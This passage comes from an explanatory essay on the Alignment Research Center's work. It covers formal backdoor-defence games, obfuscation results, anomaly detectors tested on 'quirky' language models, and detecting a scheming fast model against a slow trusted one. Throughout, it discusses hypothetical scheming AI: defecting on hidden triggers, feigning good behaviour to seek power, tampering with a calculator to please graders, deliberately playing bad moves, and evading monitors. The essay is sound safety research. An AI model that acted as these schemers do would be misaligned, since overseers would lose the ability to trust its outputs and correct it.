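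The recorder also needs something to explain from the start of training. A language model learns to predict text long before it is trained to guard a diamond. The explanation would have to begin as an account of why the model predicts text well, and be general enough for later training to turn it into an account of why the diamond appears on camera. ARC argues this is possible because the model's abilities carry over in the same way. The researcher accepts the argument in theory but finds the prospect "very daunting".

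As models grow, the resources needed for recording must not grow faster than those needed for training. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. Some people ask whether ARC is really proposing to train a second model that is honest by design. Winer calls this "very loosely correct", but expects developers to use the second model to align the original network and then deploy the original.

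A breaker can still suppose that someone hid the structure before training began. If the training data include an obfuscated program, and the model memorises and learns to run it, the record will show the program entering the weights but not how the program works. ARC could reply that the model doesn't understand the program either, which is fair if the aim is to match the model's knowledge. But the program could still help the model tamper with a camera.

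### A game about hidden triggers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a formal version of the problem using backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a scheming model to a model with a backdoor. The clue that prompts the schemer to defect corresponds to the trigger, and the training process corresponds to the attacker.

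Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game for a class *F* of functions that take *n* bits and output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *g* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on a random input it may differ with probability at most ε.
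4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and must say which case it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing wins half the time.

The defender gets an input to examine because the game is hopeless without one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient defender can tell from a clean one. But a developer may not need to know in advance whether a model has a backdoor if a monitor detects the trigger when it arrives, as anomaly detection aims to do.

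The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it would always win, by picking two functions that differ on a single input and calling either of them the original. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the original could output 1 on the trigger and the altered function could output 1 somewhere else. Whether or not the input was the trigger, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 at a random place and an input on which it outputs 0.

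### When the defender can win

For a defender with unlimited computation, the result depends on the class's VC dimension *d*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

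where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two on the input in question, then repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which *f* and *g* differ, so most of the learned functions behave like the original. With *d* = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

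This method takes exponential time in general. For defenders limited to polynomial time, the paper has three main results:

- If there is an efficient way to learn the functions in a class from examples, there is also an efficient way to defend the class.
- The reverse is false, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a truly random function. Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.
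- If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient method can defend the class of all circuits of polynomial size. The original and altered circuits can differ on the trigger alone, and the defender still does no better than a coin toss by any noticeable margin.

In the simplest example behind the second result, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal move. A less trivial version gives each function one exceptional input. The attacker then always has a legal move, but the defender wins by checking whether the input it receives is the exceptional one.

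The third result formalizes the obfuscation problem. Under these assumptions, no detector can take any finished circuit and efficiently flag the inputs that set off a hidden exception, because such a detector would win the game. A discriminator does exist for each altered circuit, since a program could compare the input with the trigger, but the defender can't find it.

The theorem shows that a worst-case method can't rely on finding every hidden exception from the weights alone. It is not a complete counterexample to Christiano's test of whether a behavior occurs for the normal reason, because the circuits in the proof have outputs that look random. They have no regularity, such as a diamond that stays on camera, for an explanation to account for.

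### Looking at the mechanism

One of the defences in the paper resembles anomaly detection more closely. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag an input if the tree reads too many bits before reaching a leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, and the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so fewer than one in a million inputs cause a false alarm. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the altered one. At least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on every one of them. This fraction can't exceed ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 60. If the altered tree's leaf is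 shallower than 30, the original's must be deeper than 30, which also happens for fewer than one in a million random triggers.

The defender runs the tree only on the suspicious input and examines how it reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and would like to find more of them. An obvious check for logical formulas is to flag any input that gives a gate a combination of values that would be rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple two-variable formula on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true, so a defender might need to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. The paper left open whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size circuits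 of logarithmic depth.

### How well the game fits a scheming model

The attacker in the game is weaker than a schemer in one respect, because its trigger is random, whereas a schemer decides whether to defect by reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting defence may work only because fresh samples are unlikely to contain a random trigger. It also trains new models from scratch, and these could become schemers for the same reasons as the original model. ARC expects mechanistic defences to transfer better to schemers, since they could look for the step at which the model concludes that it is in training.

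In another respect the attacker is stronger than ordinary training, which is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an indistinguishability obfuscator. But Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that training obfuscates a model in a looser sense, because trained networks are so hard for researchers to reverse-engineer.

Developers can also watch training, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the obfuscation proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily spot the trigger. ARC has suggested a version of the game in which the defender sees all of the attacker's computation. Other suggested versions limit the attacker's computation or require the original function to come from a dataset.

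*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure then learns the hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. The obfuscation theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes an attacker who chooses the altered function directly.

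Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was learnable and the attacker used 10,000 examples of triggers, the models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both the models and the defender stayed close to 50%. This supports ARC's view that how a structure gets into a model affects whether anyone can recover it. However, Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and developers have none for a schemer that has never defected.

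Recording training also isn't enough if someone has tampered with its random numbers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes another construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that stays hidden even from someone who can see the whole model and all its training data. Kaneko notes that it works by altering the random choices of an otherwise faithful training procedure. Developers who rely on a training record would therefore have to generate their own random numbers.

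*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also analyses a related game with a fixed distribution, in which the attacker chooses the inputs. These conditions make the defender's task easier in one way and harder in another, so the results neither strengthen nor weaken the 2024 theorems. A defender could also give up on detection and correct the suspect model's outputs instead. In work from the same year, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed how to do this for some simple classes of functions without finding the backdoor.

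### Quirky language models

If developers can't find an explanation, they can still look for unusual activity inside a model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested how well this works. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and several other subjects.

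The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names and were then tested on hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. An earlier version of the datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. With more names, the main detector did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

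Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal activity on a new question was from its activity on trusted questions. Others estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer, or counted internal features that had never been active on trusted questions. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

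The best detectors that used only trusted data averaged about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When a detector could also use unlabelled test cases, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. But the averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral: average detector (best) | Llama: average detector (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
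| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Part of the reason is that most detectors measured much the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two common distance measures had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to fail together. Detectors based on each part's contribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't help. Performance depended most on how far apart the Alice and Bob cases lay in the model's internal activity. Where the cases overlapped almost completely, no detector did well.

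The trusted set also differed from the test set in ways unrelated to Bob. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" over 99% of the time in the trusted set and "false" over 99% of the time in the test set. This is another case of the harmless novelty problem, where a detector that looks for anything unusual can mistake a normal case for an anomaly.

Some of Llama's low scores may reflect a failure to learn the quirk, since anomalies were generally harder to detect where Bob's name changed the model's behaviour less. But Llama did learn the quirk on populations and sentiment, so this can't explain all of its low scores. The researchers don't know whether detection gets harder as models train on more data or these two models happen to differ.

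The researchers also adapted the kind of probe that had worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, replacing the questions about deception with common misconceptions. The probe averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, even though the quirks were simple and nobody had tried to hide anything in these models.

### The odds in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the odds of this premise at "less than 50-50". His estimate reflects a guess about how the difficulty of explaining a behaviour grows relative to the difficulty of finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviour, and ARC hopes to use it to find the explanations too.

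He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. This is lower because, besides explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, the methods must work on models trained on real-world data and answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling can't. In 2025, the former ARC researcher put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and recalled that others at ARC usually said 10% to 20%. Christiano says the plan has since become more specific and easier to prove wrong. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

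## Behaviour learned as bare fact, and agreement with a slow trusted model

Christiano's 10% is for methods that also work on models trained on real-world data, and much of what such a model does has no reason inside the model. For example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full account of why would include the 2008 election and the economic conditions behind it, but the network contains no deeper reason than that the two words appeared together in its training data.

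ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity. These facts are a problem for the premise that normal behaviour has a short explanation, because an explanation has to assume some facts and it is unclear which ones it may assume. The former ARC researcher thinks the plan is most likely to fail here, and recalls that the team often postponed its hardest questions until someone had dealt with this problem.

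### Where to stop explaining

Suppose an explanation can include, as an unexplained assumption, anything that holds reliably in training. One such assumption would be that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, since it did so in every test. That assumption fits an honest model and a scheming one equally well, so a detector could not use it to tell them apart.

The harm from a bare fact depends on which part of the computation it describes. An explanation can include the bare fact that a schemer always decided to be honest (*d* = 0 in the earlier formula), because the detector can still check *d* on a new input. If the bare fact is instead that the outputs are always good, the detector has no internal step to check. The explanation therefore has to trace the outputs back at least to the step where good behaviour could stop.

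Now suppose the search must continue wherever a deeper reason exists. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and use both facts without any theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a search rewarded for finding this connection may use its computation to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. There is no limit to how much computation such discoveries could require, so the search might use far more than training did without reaching anything related to deception.

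In 2025 ARC hoped to prioritise what to explain instead of setting a cutoff. It called this problem capacity allocation, and proposed concentrating on behaviour that could have catastrophic consequences. The search for explanations would get a fixed share of the computation used for training. A scoring rule, which ARC did not have, would direct the search to the most important and most easily explained parts first. The rule should give no credit for explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack". But if a model behaves well in tests because it seeks power and good behaviour helps it get power, the search should easily find both steps of that explanation.

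The former ARC researcher doubts that a model's reasoning can be separated from its knowledge of the world, so telling the search to explain only the reasoning may not work. Developers may also need some of that knowledge explained. For example, to estimate how often a schemer will come across its signal for a coup, they need to know what it expects to see after deployment. And a model, like a person, may have many habits and no record of what caused them, so the search could waste its budget on those habits instead.

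ARC usually answered that an explanation only needs to cover what the model itself knows. The researcher worried that this treats the model too much like a person. At the time, ARC was studying small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

### Tools and people outside the model

Some of the facts that explain a model's success are not in its weights. A model that solves maths problems by running code relies partly on the Python interpreter, and one that uses a search engine relies on what people have put on the web. ARC again concluded that the explanation should include as much about these outside facts as the model has learned.

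The former ARC researcher could not see what such an explanation would account for. A model's accuracy on a set of problems depends on both the model and its tools. An explanation limited to the model's beliefs would seem to show only why the model expects to be accurate, whereas ARC wants to explain why it is accurate.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the target is the real accuracy. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as a calculator giving correct results, and developers would learn these facts by training something to predict them. Under gradient descent, a model learns things that lower its loss. Christiano argues that if developers learn everything about the environment needed to predict that loss, they will have learned at least everything the model could have.

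This settles what the explanation is about, but a fact learned this way may stop being true. Suppose a model gains access to the calculator's code and changes it to return whatever answers its graders want. "The calculator is accurate" was true in every clean case, so an explanation that relies on it would still predict correct answers after the change. To catch the change, the explanation must also include the fact that nobody alters the calculator, and the detector must recognise that the model's action has made this false. Explaining events by a contractor's goals carries the same risk.

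The tool might also be a new AI system that the model has built. Christiano agrees that both people and the model would then be uncertain whether the new system is aligned. ARC plans to align systems of the current kind, but its plan does not guarantee that the systems they go on to build will be aligned.

### Copying the choices that training makes

A commenter on the former ARC researcher's first post pointed out that training already faces the same problem and solves it. A network doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, so it has to learn something more general about falling. It also has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody gives it a rule for deciding which facts to memorise and which to compress, but gradient descent arrives at a workable mixture by lowering the loss.

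The commenter hopes that a suitable objective for explanations would accept a fact without a reason only where training had done so. A schemer works out that behaving well serves its goal, so its good behaviour is not a memorised fact. An objective that properly paralleled training would therefore have to include that reasoning in the explanation.

The researcher was not persuaded. Training favours simple models that fit the data, so it is not very surprising that models learn general rules where they help. But that preference doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. An explanation also has to cover the scheming, which doesn't affect training performance, while leaving out countless other things that don't affect it either.

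The formula supports this objection. "*d* is always 0" predicts the training outputs exactly as well as a full account of why the model sets *d* to 0, and it is shorter, so an objective that rewards only accuracy and brevity would select it. This is harmless if the detector can check *d*. But a schemer may have no separate step like *d*, and the objective might then select the explanation "its answers are accurate".

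### Postponing the problem

ARC has mostly avoided bare facts by studying networks that do purely mathematical tasks. For example, the claim that a network finds the second-largest number in 85% of random lists is a mathematical statement about two algorithms, and explaining it requires no facts about the outside world.

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, at first defended this order of work. He argued that a formal theory of explanations that applied convincingly to neural networks would very likely be useful for something, even if anomaly detection failed. The former ARC researcher asked for an application that wouldn't require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem, because any model capable enough to be worrying will have been trained on real data.

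They had found one possible exception, but Hilton didn't think it was compelling. In it, one network generates the inputs from random numbers, the model responds, and another network judges whether the response is catastrophic. How often the response is judged catastrophic is then a purely mathematical question. But the generator had to be trained on real data, and much of the search for explanations could be wasted on why it produces the inputs it does. Another commenter suggested explaining the generator while it trains, which should add little computation. This would still require an explanation of why a network imitates real data well, which would again involve bare facts.

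Hilton doesn't think that bare facts are a bigger challenge than formalising explanations, and expects them to be easier to handle once there is a formal theory. But the exchange convinced Hilton that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

### What developers may learn from samples

ARC used to accept bare facts even in systems with fully specified rules, and its earlier overview gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example. Christiano later called accepting such facts scary, because anyone who accepts a network's estimate of a queen's value without a reason will find it hard to say why "the model tells the truth" needs one.

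By 2026 ARC had changed its position. It now expects everything in a purely computational system to have an explanation. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess network 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC wants to predict that figure from the network's workings, more accurately than it could by playing many games. It allows bare facts only about data from an unknown source. Christiano notes that this makes the plan more ambitious, but also means that ARC can't excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity.

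In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer explains why developers may treat data differently from the model. Analysing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so developers have to count the requests. Relying on samples of the model's behaviour is dangerous because training has heavily optimised its weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised nature in that way, so developers can learn about the data from samples, provided that they analyse the model's internals.

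Christiano also argues that a search that prefers simple facts would collect a great many facts like "'Obama' follows 'Barack'", which takes only a tiny set of parameters, and derive the model's behaviour from them. One could treat "the model always behaves well" as a fact about the data by supposing that the cases were drawn at random and that any case on which this model misbehaved was thrown out. But stating this hypothesis requires a description of the model, so it is about as complicated as the model itself.

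This is a good answer to the worry that "it behaves well" would count as a bare fact. It also makes the gravity problem less serious, since developers could learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth as two separate facts about the data. They would still have to decide which facts about the world to learn. Christiano wants roughly the ones the model learned, and admits that this is a question of capacity allocation.

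In Winer's simplest example, an input *x* follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and an unknown average. Developers use samples to estimate the average, then calculate the model's expected output from its workings. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails whenever *x* is above 4, which happens about once in 32,000 cases. If developers only run the model on 1,000 samples, they have a 97% chance of seeing no failure. If they use the same samples to estimate the average, and know from analysing the model that it fails above 4, they can calculate the failure rate with a typical error of about 13%.

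But the calculation depends on *x* being normally distributed. Suppose one case in 10,000 comes from another source and is far above 4. The true failure rate is then about four times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 samples include none of these cases. Winer says the method probably needs some prior assumptions about the distribution, and Christiano acknowledges in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that what developers learn about the data has to generalise well. Anomaly detection most needs this generalisation in rare situations, where samples provide the least help.

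Not all of a model's data comes from nature, and some of it may be chosen to mislead. A robber could feed false pictures to the vault's cameras, and another AI system could also supply misleading data. Once a model acts in the world, its own actions also affect the data it receives. Developers who learned about such data only from samples would be relying on evidence that an adversary had shaped.

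Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data, but that in a few months it turned a problem nobody knew how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions. Christiano is fairly optimistic and expects that if ARC fails here, it will also have failed to explain networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter.

### A fast model that should agree with a slow one

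ARC often works on a simpler problem, called safe distillation, in which the meaning of "anomaly" is clear. Developers have a trusted model, *T*, that answers questions by reasoning for a very long time. They train a faster and more capable model, *U*, to give the same answers. *U* might be a schemer that stops cooperating once deployed. The detector has to flag inputs where *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would give, and it must run about as fast as *U*, which leaves no time to run *T*.

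This removes the puzzle about nanobots and new drills. The detector should pass the new defence if *T* would have approved it, and flag it otherwise. ARC considers safe distillation strictly easier than the general problem, and something it must be able to solve on the way to solving that problem. Safe distillation isn't obviously impossible, since *U* has learned to give *T*'s answers and a detector as capable as *U* might predict them by looking at the right parts of *U*.

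The slow model might be a weaker AI system that gets much more time to think. ARC did not rule out that someone could build such a model, but mostly assumed its existence as an intermediate step. It is unclear to what extent extra time can make up for lower ability. A system that developers trust for short tasks might also become less trustworthy after reasoning at great length or debating with many copies of itself.

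ARC hoped that a slow judge of this kind would also help ration the search for explanations. Developers could treat *U* and the judge as one large computation and explain why the judge almost never reports a catastrophe. By working backwards from the judge's verdict, they might find the parts of *U* that matter for safety and ignore the rest. But ARC had no method for working backwards, and the former ARC researcher didn't think a judge brought ARC much closer to rationing the search.

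### The chess network and exhaustive search

As the researcher understood the plan for safe distillation, the detector would match parts of *U* with parts of *T* that play the same role. The researcher's counterexample is a pair of chess players with no parts that play the same role.

Let *T* be minimax, a procedure that follows every line of play to the end of the game and assumes that each side chooses its best move. It plays perfectly but takes exponential time. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking five moves ahead for each side means examining about 590 trillion lines. Let *U* be a strong chess network that picks a move quickly. The two often agree. The detector has to explain why they agree, and then flag cases where *U* deliberately plays a bad move.

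A network might respond to an exposed king or a trapped bishop, while minimax examines trillions of lines and only passes wins, losses and draws back from the ends of games. Neither program has steps that correspond to the other's. They agree because of facts about chess, such as that an exposed king often leads to a loss, and neither contains a derivation of those facts.

An anomaly is clearly defined in this case as *U* choosing a move that minimax would reject. But the definition only specifies the right answer for each position. As with primes, it doesn't provide a fast test, and it doesn't explain why *U* usually chooses the right move.

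A builder could reply that the detector doesn't need matching parts. Suppose *U* gives each move a score and normally plays the highest. If it scores three moves at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20 and then plays the third, the detector can flag the move without consulting minimax. This would catch a schemer that works out the best move but plays another. But it relies on *U*'s scores being a good guide to minimax, and the only support for this is that the two agreed on past positions, so the explanation has accepted their agreement as a bare fact. A schemer could also give high scores to the moves that serve its own goal, without working out which move is best in chess.

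The former ARC researcher similarly concludes that even with a slow trusted model, developers can do little except detect anomalies by comparison with past examples, which is the general problem that safe distillation was meant to simplify.

In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described a different way to handle chess. The detector would estimate how likely the network is to win a game against a given opponent. If the network deliberately plays badly, a good explanation of how it works should lead to a lower estimate, even though the explanation contains no statement that the network has stopped trying. For a possible takeover, the detector could similarly estimate how likely people would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated. Christiano points out that this doesn't work if the investigation wouldn't uncover the takeover. Developers would then have to return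 to the question of what caused their observations.

This approach avoids the search for matching parts, but it still requires an explanation of both the network and the opponent. If people wrote the opponent program by hand, Christiano expects they will have to write some of the explanation by hand too, and conjectures that this is not much harder than designing the program. Minimax is a severe test of that conjecture because the program takes only a few lines, yet chess players have needed centuries to work out even rough rules for which positions are won.

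Perfect chess is an extreme case, but the researcher is just as pessimistic about more realistic pairs. If *U* answers in a single pass through its network and *T* writes out a long chain of reasoning, their steps may have little in common even when their answers agree. If both can also search the web or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what the web contains and what those people know.
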